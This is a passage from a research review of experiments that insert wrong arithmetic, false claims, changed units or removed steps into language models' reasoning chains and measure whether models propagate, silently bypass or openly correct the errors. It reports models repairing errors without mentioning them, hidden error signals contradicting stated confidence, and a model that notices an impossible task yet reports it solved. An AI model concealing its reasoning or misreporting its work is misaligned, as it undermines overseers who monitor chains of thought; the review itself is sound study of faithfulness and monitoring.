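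The inference itself also has a problem. Jarvis, Keage and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind*, point out that a dissociation is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for inferring more than one underlying process. They recommend a stricter test, plotting one measure against the other across all conditions. If a single hidden quantity drives both measures, and each rises whenever it does, the points must lie on one rising curve. They reanalysed a well-known study in which people with psychopathy were worse than healthy people at judging others' feelings but not at judging their beliefs. The results were consistent with a single curve.

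A single quantity, how strongly the rest of the text counts against the wrong number, could also explain much of GPT-4's behaviour. On this account, if the evidence is weak, the model builds on the wrong number. If it is moderate, the model writes the right number and carries on, much as a reader does with a typo, a comparison that one commenter made under Gao's post. If it is strong, the model redoes the sum or comments on it. Stronger evidence would then turn some propagated errors into unfaithful recoveries and some unfaithful recoveries into faithful ones, so the unfaithful share could go up or down. With errors of 101, GPT-4 repaired 87% of chains faithfully, which left at most 13% for unfaithful recoveries, so their share had to fall from the earlier 20%. This account also predicts the significant difference that Yee and colleagues found between the two responses.

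But a single scale cannot explain everything, because a condition that produces more recoveries should then not produce fewer faithful ones. Garbled letters raised Claude 3 Opus's recovery rate from 68% to 99% but lowered its faithful recoveries from 3% to 1%. The warning raised recovery only to 75%, yet faithful recoveries rose to 15%. GPT-4 recovered from 97% of both copying errors and calculation errors of 101, but it did so faithfully in 66% of chains with copying errors and 87% of those with calculation errors. So at least two things seem to vary. Testing this formally would require the individual responses, which Yee and colleagues have published with their code.

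However, the results seem to show that repairing an error and acknowledging it can vary separately, without establishing that the model has separate mechanisms for reaching the answer. A request to notice and fix mistakes naturally encourages a model to mention them, and a miscopied number can be corrected without new working. Claude 3 Opus recovered from ordinary calculation errors nearly as often as GPT-4 did, but it recovered faithfully in 3% of chains, compared with 57% for GPT-4. Different training in how to write a reply would explain that gap at least as well as a different way of reasoning.

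Outside researchers could not examine GPT-4's internal activity, but Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined that of four open reasoning models in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They measured the average difference in activity between silent recoveries and ordinary correct runs, then added that difference to the models' activity while the models searched other solutions for mistakes. On a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, the models found about five percentage points more of the errors, and subtracting the difference made them worse at finding errors. This suggests that silent repair and open detection rely partly on the same internal processes. The effect is modest, though, and reasoning models may not work as GPT-4 did.

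A model can also carry information about an error without mentioning it. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small chat model. Given one chain that ended in a wrong answer and one that ended in a right answer, the classifier identified the wrong one about 95% of the time. Yet the model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong chains and 4.87 for right ones. "Awareness" may be too strong, since the classifier could partly be detecting hard problems. The information was also of little use for repairs. Having the model revise every answer lowered accuracy by three points, and having it revise only the wrong ones raised accuracy by one. When GPT-4 reached the correct 100 barrels without comment after a false 7, it may have detected the error or copied the 5 from the question,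 and the annotators could not tell which.

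## Five kinds of edit tried on thirteen models

Yee and colleagues tested only wrong numbers, and mostly on a model released in early 2023. Aravindan and Kejriwal tried five kinds of edit on thirteen models from 2024 and 2025, including Mistral's Ministral 3B, the smallest at 3 billion parameters, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results below come from the third version of their paper, dated April 2026, which differs a good deal from the March version on one of the edits.

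The problems come from GSM8K, the hardest of the four sets of school problems that Yee and colleagues used. Each has a whole-number answer and a worked solution. For each kind of edit, Aravindan and Kejriwal picked 100 problems at random and gave every model the question and the first part of the solution, once intact and once edited. Each time, the model wrote the remaining steps and the answer. The drop in accuracy with the edited version measures the damage. These partial solutions came from the dataset, whereas Lanham and colleagues and Yee and colleagues edited text that the model itself had written.

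### What each edit changes

For the wrong-arithmetic edit, a program changes the result of one equation. In one problem, Mona joins nine groups of four other players in a video game, and the edited solution gives 9 × 4 = 15. The buttons problem, with 42 + 14 = 54, is another example. The correct result appears nowhere in the text, so the model can get it only by redoing the calculation.

The changed-units edit leaves every statement true. In one problem, Larry jogs for 30 minutes on each of eight days, and the question asks for the total in hours. The original solution converts 240 minutes to 4 hours. The edited one correctly gives the total as 14,400 seconds, so the model has to divide by 3,600 instead of 60.

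The false-claim edit keeps the correct equation and adds a wrong one. For example, after a correct calculation that three quarters of a 4,000-gallon tank is 3,000 gallons, the edit adds a sentence saying that the problem's author thinks the result is −8,528. Aravindan and Kejriwal call this edit "sycophancy", the usual word for a chat model's tendency to agree with people.

For the removed-steps edit, the program deletes part of the working and asks for the answer immediately. In one problem, John's weight bench can hold 1,000 pounds, he wants to stay 20% below that, and he weighs 250 pounds. In the edited solution, the working ends after calculating that 20% is 200 pounds, and the next words are "Therefore, the answer is:". The model still has to do two subtractions to reach 550.

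The extra-text edit keeps the whole solution and adds irrelevant remarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote these additions, as well as the changes of unit, and they are less harmless than intended. In one example, Rachel is four years older than Leah and their ages add up to 34, so Rachel is 19. The added text mentions Rachel's favorite number and gives birth years of 2004 for Rachel and 2008 for Leah, but it has them turning 22 and 19 in 2025 instead of 21 and 17.

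### The losses

The table shows accuracy in percent with the intact opening and with the edited one for six of the thirteen models. The last three rows show average losses in percentage points, and the final two are calculated from the paper's figures for individual models. The "five smallest" models, those listed at 8 billion parameters or fewer, are the first four in the table and Ministral 8B.

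| Model | Wrong arithmetic | Changed units | False claim | Removed steps | Extra text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 → 22 | 83 → 50 | 86 → 79 | 78 → 63 | 99 → 93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 → 39 | 85 → 74 | 95 → 88 | 91 → 91 | 95 → 97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 → 61 | 87 → 80 | 90 → 73 | 92 → 89 | 89 → 89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 → 73 | 97 → 77 | 97 → 99 | 97 → 97 | 100 → 96 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 → 92 | 99 → 91 | 98 → 98 | 98 → 98 | 99 → 99 |
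| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 → 99 | 100 → 98 | 99 → 100 | 98 → 98 | 98 → 99 |
| Average loss, all thirteen | 18.0 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Average loss, five smallest | 40.6 | 15.4 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Average loss, other eight | 3.9 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Wrong arithmetic did the most damage overall, with an average loss of 18 points, but hardly any of the models lost close to that amount. The five smallest lost 41 points on average and the other eight lost 4. For those eight, changing a unit did slightly more damage than wrong arithmetic.

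GPT-4o-mini lost 25 points to wrong arithmetic and none to false claims, although both edits inserted a false equation. The false-claim edit leaves the right result in the preceding sentence, where the model can copy it. GPT-4 had the same advantage with copying errors in Yee and colleagues' experiment. The two edits also differ in plausibility, since a tank filled to −8,528 gallons is absurd, while 54 looks like a reasonable sum. The experiment changes both factors together, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

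### Three responses to a false sum

In the buttons problem, GPT-4o-mini halved the false 54 without comment. Aravindan and Kejriwal contrast this with two responses to a problem about money. Carmen needs $7 more to have twice as much as Jethro, and Patricia has $60, three times as much as Jethro. Jethro therefore has $20 and Carmen $33, and the three have $113 together. The edited solution gives 40 − 7 as 89, so a model that used 89 would answer $169.

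Gemini 3 Flash recalculated the amounts and called the 89 a typo. Mistral Large, a much bigger model than the two Ministrals, first wrote that it would review the partial solution and correct any mistakes. It then recalculated every amount from the question and reached $113, but never mentioned the 89. With the intact opening, it had only added up the three amounts.

Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that Mistral Large detected something suspicious but either could not or did not try to say what it was. The two openings differ only in that one figure, so the 89 probably did trigger the review, although each was run only once and the difference could be due to chance. But a model can start again from the question without locating the mistake. Under Yee and colleagues' rules, the response would count as a faithful recovery because it shows the new calculation.

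The paper treats the three responses as evidence of fundamentally different reasoning strategies, but the models were given very unequal mistakes. GPT-4o-mini was given 54 instead of 56. The other two models were given a subtraction that made the number larger, with a result of 89 that was off by 56. Yee and colleagues found that models recover more often from large errors, so GPT-4o-mini might have caught the mistake if it had been given the subtraction, and Gemini 3 Flash might have missed the smaller error.

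The paper gives examples of these responses but doesn't count them, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's 99 right answers could be almost any mixture of self-correction and silent bypass. The models also didn't write the openings themselves, and they may detect errors in such text more readily than in their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports an average "blind spot" of 64.5% for errors in a model's own output that it can catch in outside text. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4 is 41.4%.

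Whether GPT-4o-mini made a mistake depends on what counts as one. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) uses a language model to find the first wrong step in a solution, and tells it not to count later steps that correctly apply valid reasoning to an earlier wrong result. By that rule, GPT-4o-mini calculated half of 54 correctly and failed only to check the earlier steps. The same study found that small chat models, including Llama 3.1 8B, mostly fail to detect errors while reasoning, which fits Llama's 35-point loss here.

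### When the step is true but the unit has changed

Changing the units lowered Ministral 3B's score by 33 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 20. In one problem that called for an answer in minutes, the edited solution switched to seconds, and GPT-4o-mini answered 9,600 seconds. That equals 160 minutes, but it counts as wrong because GSM8K accepts only one number. In another problem, where the edit replaced 180 minutes with 10,800 seconds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out the inconsistency and converted back to minutes.

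Aravindan and Kejriwal warn that many of the questions don't specify a unit. If a question asks only how long something will take, an answer in seconds is as correct as one in minutes, so some of the recorded losses must be right answers in an unexpected unit. They observe that the more robust models tend to return to the units used in the question. This is sensible, but it has as much to do with presenting an answer as with reasoning. Marking equivalent quantities as correct, or using only questions like Larry's that name the unit, would show how much of the loss remains.

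This is also the edit on which the versions of the paper disagree. In the March abstract, Aravindan and Kejriwal reported that changed units caused losses of 20% to 30% even in the largest models. They inferred that tracking units might require changes to how models are built or trained, and advised against relying on models for this without outside checks. The April tables no longer support that warning for the largest models, since none of the eight larger models loses more than 8 points and Mistral Large loses 1. The new abstract mentions losses above 5% for mid-sized models.

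### A false remark that changed the question

Most models ignored the false claims or openly rejected them, as DeepSeek's V3.2 did in one of the paper's examples. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, losing 17 points. Gemma 3 4B, half its size, lost 7.

The most curious case is Ministral 8B's answer to a problem about squats. Someone did 30 squats yesterday and plans each day to "increase my number of squats by 5 more than the previous day". The question is how many they will do the day after tomorrow. The supplied solution already gave 35 for today, 40 for tomorrow and 45 for the day after, and the model confirmed 45 when the solution was intact. The edited version added that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B then wrote that it would reinterpret the problem, made the daily increase itself grow by 5, and got 35, 45 and 60, without using the 4.

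Aravindan and Kejriwal count this as a failure in which the false remark destabilized the model's reasoning, and they attribute most of the losses from false claims to such reinterpretations. But they print only this one example, and Ministral 8B lost just 2 points on the whole set. The new reading is also fairly reasonable, since an increase of "5 more than the previous day", taken literally, could well grow every day. A reader who learned that the author disagreed with 45 might also look for another reading, though no reading gives 4.

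This case fits none of the three outcomes that Jia and Mu distinguish. The model answered wrongly, so it neither bypassed nor corrected the false equation, but it also never used the false number in its calculation. The change from 45 to 60 would still count toward a flip rate, as though the model had built on the edit.

### Removed steps and irrelevant text

Removing steps lowered the score of only one of the eight larger models, DeepSeek V3.2, by one point. Aravindan and Kejriwal conclude that larger models can fill in missing steps through stronger implicit reasoning, meaning calculation that they don't write down. But in their own example, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote out the missing steps before answering, even though it was asked for the answer straight away. Because the edit doesn't stop a model from putting the steps back, it can't show what the model can work out internally. Lanham and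 colleagues came closer to testing that when they cut a chain short and asked for the answer immediately.

Smaller models generally had more trouble. Ministral 3B lost 15 points, and in the printed example it answered 17 without filling the gap. Ministral 8B lost 10. But Gemma 3 4B lost none, although it had lost 56 points with wrong arithmetic, so it could evidently continue from an incomplete solution much better than from an incorrect one.

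The extra-text result is the least informative of the five. In all three examples printed in the paper, the supplied solution already contains the final answer, so the model only has to find and copy it. With intact solutions, Ministral 3B got 99% right in this set and 78% to 86% in the other four, which suggests that it was often copying here. A small loss in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether irrelevant remarks would disrupt a calculation that the model still had to do.

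A model can give a wrong answer even when it only has to copy the right one. In one problem, Layla scored 104 goals in four hockey games and Kristin scored 80, and the solution gives their average as 92. The padding around the solution included league statistics, attendance figures and the weather. Ministral 8B answered 46, which is the players' combined 184 goals divided by four games. The many remarks about goals per game may have led it to switch to a per-game average, but this is only a guess because the model gave no working.

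### How far size protects a model

For each edit, Aravindan and Kejriwal fitted a straight line relating a model's robustness ratio to the logarithm of its size. The slope for wrong arithmetic is 0.194, so the expected ratio rises by about 0.19 when a model has ten times as many parameters. The slope is 0.065 for changed units, 0.031 for removed steps, 0.026 for false claims and 0.006 for extra text.

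Five of the thirteen model sizes are guesses, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose how large their closed models are. The paper says it can't guarantee these estimates. It lists three of the models only as "medium" or "large", and an earlier version gave their sizes as 1 trillion and 1.5 trillion parameters. The estimate of 8 billion for GPT-4o-mini also strengthens the trend, because it places the model beside Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, which had similar losses. If GPT-4o-mini is much larger, it is a counterexample to the trend.

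The open models give a clearer picture, because their makers publish the sizes. Here are the losses from wrong arithmetic for all eight:

| Model | Parameters | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 3 billion | 58 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 35 |
| Ministral 8B | 8 billion | 29 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 3 |
| Mistral Large | 675 billion | 8 |
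| DeepSeek V3.2 | 685 billion | 6 |

The losses fall steeply as models grow to 8 billion parameters and are small from 109 billion upwards, but no models between those sizes were tested. Among the four large models, the two biggest did slightly worse than the other two. A straight line therefore describes the relationship between size and loss poorly, and the study gives no reason to expect that making a large model larger would help. The models also differ in how they were trained, and "Fragility of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" acknowledges that it did not separate the effect of training from that of size.

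Weak arithmetic may also explain part of the small models' losses. Aravindan and Kejriwal compared correct openings with edited ones, but did not test the models with no opening. Ministral 3B got 80% right when the dataset supplied correct first steps, but we don't know how many problems it could have solved alone. A model that can't solve a problem unaided can't recover from a wrong opening even if it detects the mistake, which may account for part of the drop to 22%. GSM8K is easy for the large models, which could presumably have solved almost all of these problems from scratch, so their losses may not stay small on harder questions.

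### What 100 problems can establish

A score based on 100 problems is imprecise. GPT-5.2 got 92 right after the arithmetic edits, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 96%. Qwen3 235B got 96 right, with an interval of about 90% to 98%. These intervals overlap too much to rank the larger models. Ministral 3B clearly did worse than GPT-5.2, with 22 right and an interval of about 15% to 31%.

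Comparing a model with itself is more sensitive, because it worked on the same problems both times. GPT-5.2 got 99 right with the intact openings, so at most one problem could have gone from wrong to right after the edit. To fall to 92, either seven answers turned wrong and none turned right, or eight turned wrong and one turned right. If the edit had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be

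2 × (1/2)⁷ ≈ 0.016 for seven against none, and

2 × (9 + 1) × (1/2)⁹ ≈ 0.039 for eight against one.

GPT-5.2's loss is therefore probably real, although with 65 combinations of model and edit, chance alone could produce an occasional result like this. Several models did better with an edited opening than with an intact one. Ministral 8B gained 3 points with irrelevant text, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Scout each gained 2 with false claims. Nothing in those edits should have helped, so a loss of two or three points is weak evidence that an edit did harm.

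The asterisks that mark some of the paper's results as statistically significant are hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B's fall from 96 to 61 has none, while Ministral 3B's fall from 99 to 93 with extra text has three, which stand for 99% significance. Any ordinary test of whether an edit changed a model's accuracy would find much stronger evidence for Llama's fall. In each set, the asterisks go to the models with the largest losses, so they may mark models that stand out from the rest. Aravindan and Kejriwal don't explain the test, and the raw scores are a better guide.

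### Models released in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the five edits on the chat models released during 2026. The nearest test is a single example in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), which added a short misleading statement to a GSM8K question whose answer is 623. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten runs, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. When asked separately whether the statement would change their answer, both models said no.

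The misleading statement was part of the question here, and a model has more reason to accept a user's statement than a sum it can check. The example shows that a short false statement can still mislead a model far stronger than GPT-4o-mini on a school-level problem, but not how often this happens, because Zeng and colleagues chose it to illustrate a failure.

Two other studies from October 2026 test whether recent models find faults in material they are given, though neither edits a reasoning step. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave thirteen models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.1, problems about the forces in bridge-like frames and had them judge students' solutions. The models that solved the most problems were not necessarily the most reliable judges. This is a reason to be cautious about the size trend in GSM8K, where the strong solvers were mostly also the strong checkers. *Language models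 can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gave models tasks that had no valid solution. Newer models rejected more of these tasks than their predecessors did, but a model could notice that a task was impossible and still report it as solved.

Resistance to a false sum doesn't extend to every kind of disturbance. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) left the reasoning alone and changed the wording of questions while keeping their meaning. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, the most harmful word-level change, such as a typing error or a misplaced space, lowered scores by an average of 9.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.3 for GPT-5 and 6.5 for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures overstate the typical loss because they take the worst result in each group of changes, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Even so, the losses of the small model and the two large ones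 are within three points of each other, whereas a false sum hurt Llama 3.1 8B five times as much as it hurt GPT-5.2.

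## Easy and hard questions: when a wrong step changes the answer

Aravindan and Kejriwal's problems were easy for the larger models, so their results don't show how much a wrong step matters on harder questions. Jia and Mu tested this with three sets of questions: the GSM8K school problems, the MMLU exam questions and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that includes long sums, logical deductions and tracking swapped objects.

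Most of Jia and Mu's results are for Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter chat model from Google. It correctly answered 86.5% of the GSM8K questions, 74.8% of the MMLU questions and 57.9% of the BIG-Bench Hard questions. Jia and Mu use this accuracy to measure difficulty, so a "hard" question is one that is hard for the model being tested.

### Seven edits at three points in the chain

Jia and Mu kept only the questions that Gemma answered correctly in at least three steps, which left 7,691 chains. They ran a continuation test on each chain, altering one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. This produced 21,238 continuations, which they sorted into error propagation, silent bypass and self-correction. A keyword rule classified the clearer ones, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku model classified the rest.

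The first two edits in the table apply to GSM8K problems, and the remaining five apply to the other two sets. The examples about apples, the Golgi apparatus and the order of A, B and C come from the paper, and the others illustrate its definitions.

| Edit | Effect on the step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic change | Changes a number | "She buys 3 more apples" becomes "She buys 7 more apples" |
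| Operation swap | Changes an operator | 5 + 3 becomes 5 − 3 |
| Confidence injection | Asserts a wrong answer with certainty | "The answer is clearly B (Golgi apparatus)" |
| Wrong elimination | Rules out the right answer | "It can't be the mitochondria" |
| Reversed logic | Flips a conclusion | A is left of B and B is left of C, so A is right of C |
| False analogy | Adds a misleading comparison | "A cell is like a factory, and the packing department powers it" |
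| Premise contradiction | Denies a fact | "Mitochondria play no part in respiration" |

Changing a number puts an error in an intermediate step, whereas confidence injection supplies a wrong final answer. Experiments with closing answer lines show that a wrong final answer can influence a model's answer by itself.

### From high-school psychology to college mathematics

Gemma carried the error through to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu describe this as a shift from "decorative" chains, which the answer doesn't depend on, to "load-bearing" ones.

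The GSM8K figure is hard to compare with the other two because the edits were different. MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard had the same five edits, and each one propagated more often on BIG-Bench Hard. Confidence injection rose from 31.0% to 43.8%, and premise contradiction from 8.5% to 32.4%. The best evidence comes from within MMLU, where every question has four options and every subject received the same edits. Here are six of the 29 subjects:

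| Subject | Accuracy | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|
| High-school psychology | 93% | 7.5% |
| High-school biology | 88% | 13.9% |
| Clinical knowledge | 75% | 18.4% |
| Conceptual physics | 68% | 27.0% |
| Formal logic | 48% | 40.7% |
| College mathematics | 36% | 52.2% |

The highest rate was 53.7%, for a subject called global facts, but it is based on only 54 continuations. The pattern also has exceptions. Gemma did worse on econometrics (52%) than on high-school physics (67%), yet errors propagated about equally often in the two subjects (34.0% and 35.2%).

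Lucky guesses could produce part of this pattern. Suppose, as a crude illustration, that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the four options. If it knows a share k of the answers, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4.

An accuracy of 36% gives a k of about 15%, so the other 21 points are lucky guesses. These would make up 59% of the correct answers in college mathematics, compared with 2.5% in high-school psychology. Jia and Mu kept all correct answers, including lucky guesses, and a guess is easy to change with a sentence that favors another option. In that case, the text still influences the answer more on hard questions, as they claim, but the original steps may have done little to produce the original answer.

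The study also did not test harmless edits for comparison, so on a hard question even a small change of wording might have changed the answer. Jia and Mu did check whether the continuations reused the inserted text. On GSM8K, 37.6% of the tokens found only in the edited step reappeared when the error propagated, and 27.4% when the model bypassed it. On BIG-Bench Hard, the figures were 1.7% and 0.8%. The difference is in the expected direction, but so little of the inserted text reappeared that this is weak evidence that the edit's content caused the wrong answers.

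Jia and Mu warn people who monitor models by reading their chains that the chain may not affect the answer on easy questions, and that on hard ones the model may act on a mistake before a monitor can intervene. The second concern seems too pessimistic for the many uses in which someone can read the finished chain before relying on the answer.

### Llama and a model trained to reason

Jia and Mu repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The table gives each model's accuracy with unedited chains, followed by its rate of error propagation.

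| Question set | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5%, 3.9% | 55.3%, 12.4% | 38.5%, 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8%, 22.3% | 40.8%, 62.8% | 52.4%, 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9%, 40.9% | 40.1%, 65.5% | 20.2%, 16.8% |

Llama was less accurate than Gemma on every set and followed errors more often, as the difficulty account predicts. But Llama's accuracy on GSM8K is suspiciously low. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured 86.2% for the same model in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*. DeepSeek scored 38.5%, compared with about 85% on public benchmarks, which use random sampling instead of always taking the most likely token. Accuracy in this experiment therefore reflects both how hard the questions were for the models and how the models were run.

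When an edited GSM8K chain contained a sentence such as "It is definitively the case that the answer is X", Llama usually treated the solution as finished and wrote nothing more. After text edits on GSM8K, 97.7% of its continuations were empty. Jia and Mu call this deference and leave it out of their main figures because the model accepted an answer without reasoning further. Confidence injection also asserts an answer on MMLU, so deference may have raised Llama's 62.8% there.

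The DeepSeek model had more error propagation on GSM8K than on MMLU, although it was more accurate on MMLU. Jia and Mu point out that they kept only the model's longer written solutions, which changed the mix of MMLU questions. They also suggest that training to reason made the model better at checking itself. A simpler possibility is that the model copied the right answer from its earlier thinking. A reasoning model thinks at length before writing up a solution, and the edits were in the write-up, so the original thinking may have stayed in the model's input.

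The same DeepSeek model was far less resistant to errors in its thinking. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave it contest mathematics problems, each with a worked solution as its first thought, after removing the sentences that announced the answer. With the solution otherwise intact, the model got 94.8% right. When they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the working, accuracy fell to 28.5%. The contest problems are much harder than GSM8K, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable, but DeepSeek's low rates in the table probably depend a good deal on where the edits were made.

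### Separating difficulty from the kind of edit

To find out whether GSM8K's low rate came from easy questions or weak edits, Jia and Mu filled in the missing combinations. They wrote text edits for GSM8K that asserted a wrong number, and they made numerical edits to multistep arithmetic, the long sums in BIG-Bench Hard. Gemma's rates of error propagation were:

| Kind of edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
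|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Moving from the school problems to the long sums raised error propagation by 60.6 percentage points with numerical edits, but by only 12.1 points with text edits. Jia and Mu conclude that difficulty matters far more than the kind of edit. But on the long sums, the two kinds of edit differ by 45.9 points. The results fit at least as well with the explanation that an error does the most harm when the calculation is hard and the edit damages a number it needs. Numerical edits did no more harm than text edits on two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, evaluating true-or-false expressions and counting objects. Jia and Mu say this is because a changed number is irrelevant to those tasks.

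The 3.9% also combines two kinds of edit. Swapped operators propagated in 2.6% of cases, and altered numbers propagated in 8.6%. In their separate test of edit size, Jia and Mu compare the 64.5% with the 8.6%, an increase of about sevenfold rather than the sixteenfold they emphasize.

### What "98.8% of explained deviance" means

Jia and Mu also fitted a logistic regression to 28,584 continuations. If p is the probability that an error propagates, the regression has the form

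log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × type + c × difficulty + d × type × difficulty.

Type is either numerical or text. Difficulty has four levels: GSM8K, MMLU, most of BIG-Bench Hard, and multistep arithmetic, which is the hardest. Deviance measures how badly the predicted probabilities fit what happened. Each continuation adds −2 ln(q) to the deviance, where q is the probability the regression gave to the actual outcome. An outcome with a predicted probability of 0.8 adds 0.45, and one with 0.2 adds 3.22.

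Adding type to the regression reduced the deviance by 29.4, adding difficulty reduced it by a further 3,567.0, and adding the interaction between them by 13.8. Difficulty's share of the total reduction is

3,567.0 ÷ (29.4 + 3,567.0 + 13.8) = 98.8%.

This is a share only of the variation that the regression explains. Jia and Mu don't give the deviance before any of these terms are added, but their counts imply around 32,000. The whole regression explains about 11% of that, so it leaves most of the variation in whether a particular error propagates unexplained.

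The 98.8% also doesn't show that the kind of edit hardly matters. Numerical edits did little harm on GSM8K but a lot on the long sums, and averaging largely hides this difference. About a fifth of all numerical edits propagated, compared with a quarter of text edits, so a single term for type can explain little. The top level of the difficulty scale also contains only numerical edits, although text edits on the same sums existed. Going from the rest of BIG-Bench Hard to the top level therefore changes both the task and the kind of edit, and the regression can credit the combined effect to difficulty. When Jia and Mu added difficulty before type, difficulty still got 96.7%, but this doesn't separate the two at the top level.

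### A number off by one

The size of a numerical error had little effect on how often it propagated. Adding 1 to a number led to error propagation in 6.1% of cases on GSM8K and 68.1% on multistep arithmetic. Doubling the number gave 5.9% and 66.4%. Doubling it and adding 3, the standard edit in the main experiment, gave 8.6% and 64.5%.

Yee and colleagues found that GPT-4 recovered much more often when a number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. This is compatible with the new results, because the larger edits in the new experiment were still fairly modest. Doubling 8 and adding 3 gives 19, which could pass for an ordinary slip, while adding 101 gives 109, which is less plausible. Gemma may also be less able than GPT-4 to recognize an implausible number as a sign of an error.

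### Early and late edits

Across all tasks, errors propagated in 33.5% of cases when the edit came a quarter of the way through the chain, 27.4% when it came halfway through and 22.5% when it came three quarters of the way through.

A simple model of repair predicts the reverse. As an illustration, take a chain of eight steps and suppose that the model has a 10% chance of repairing the error at each step after the edit. The chance that the error survives is then:

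- 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% after an edit at one quarter, with six steps left
- 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% after an edit at the halfway point, with four steps left
- 0.9² = 81% after an edit at three quarters, with two steps left

Late errors would do the most harm because the model has the fewest chances to repair them. But suppose an error does harm only if a later step uses it, and each later step has a 10% chance of doing so. The chance of harm is then 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47% for the early edit, 34% for the middle one and 19% for the late one, which is the order Jia and Mu found. Earlier edits would also leave more steps for new mistakes to build up if the edit made the model depart from its original reasoning. The chance of repair may also fall with each step, since Yee and colleagues suggest that an error repeated in later steps looks more and more like a correct value.

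The number of steps left seems to explain much of the pattern. Errors propagated in 19.7% of cases with one or two steps left and 41.0% with nine or more. Among chains with three or four steps left, the rates were 29.4% for early edits, 23.1% for middle edits and 30.6% for late edits, so the rate no longer falls steadily from early to late edits. Jia and Mu attribute the 30.6% rate mainly to short BIG-Bench Hard chains.

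Zhang and colleagues found the opposite order in another small chat model, Qwen2.5 7B. They changed numbers in four-step solutions to GSM8K problems and had the model continue. Accuracy fell by 14.6 points after an error in the second step, 29.6 after one in the third and 51.7 after one in the last. The loss roughly halved with each additional step after the error, which is about what would be expected if every step had the same chance of repairing it. However, an appendix to the same paper gives losses of 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points for numerical errors in those positions, which shows almost no trend. The paper doesn't reconcile the two sets of figures. An error in the last step is also a special case because it can change the final result and leave nothing to calculate. Jia and Mu made no edits later than three quarters of the way through the reasoning.

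Liao and colleagues conclude that the first step matters most. But they altered only first steps, so their experiment can't show that the same error would have done less harm in a later step.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested how a wrong step affects the model's confidence. They corrupted a step, deleted the steps after it and measured how far the correct answer's lead over the strongest alternative shrank. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a DeepSeek coding model, with 100 examples per task. They report that a step's influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through the chain and then drops sharply. But on one set of logic puzzles, it peaked at the last step for two of the three models. For Gemma on the same puzzles, corrupting a step increased the correct answer's lead on average. The late peak doesn't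 contradict the late decline that Jia and Mu found, because Jia and Mu let the model write the remaining steps, while Ye and colleagues scored the answer immediately after the damaged step.

### Mathematical models of a spreading error

Theoretical work has not settled the effect of position. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, treat reasoning as a repeated calculation in which each step uses the previous state and the question. If the question changes by an amount δ, the resulting change after K steps is at most

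(A·γᴷ + C ÷ (1 − γ) × (1 − γᴷ)) × δ.

Here γ, a number below 1, limits how much of a disturbance one step passes to the next. C limits how strongly the question affects a single step, and A is the largest relative change in the first step. Wang and colleagues infer that more steps dampen a disturbance but never remove it. They are right that it is never removed, because the model uses the altered question again at every step. But the bound shrinks with more steps only if A is larger than C ÷ (1 − γ), which their own definitions rule out by implying that A is at most C. With A = C = 1 and γ = 0.5, the bound grows from 1.5 after one step to 1.75 after two, and approaches 2. An upper limit doesn't predict what a model will do, but this one gives no reason to expect longer continuations to reduce the effect of an error. Like an altered question, an edited step stays in the input for every later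 step.

Cui, He and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought*, studied a much simplified transformer that calculates an intermediate result and then an answer. When trained on whole chains, it partially bypasses the intermediate result, basing the answer partly on that result, with a weight w below 1, and partly on the original question. With enough worked examples in the prompt, a mistake of size δ in the intermediate result therefore changes the answer by only about w × δ.

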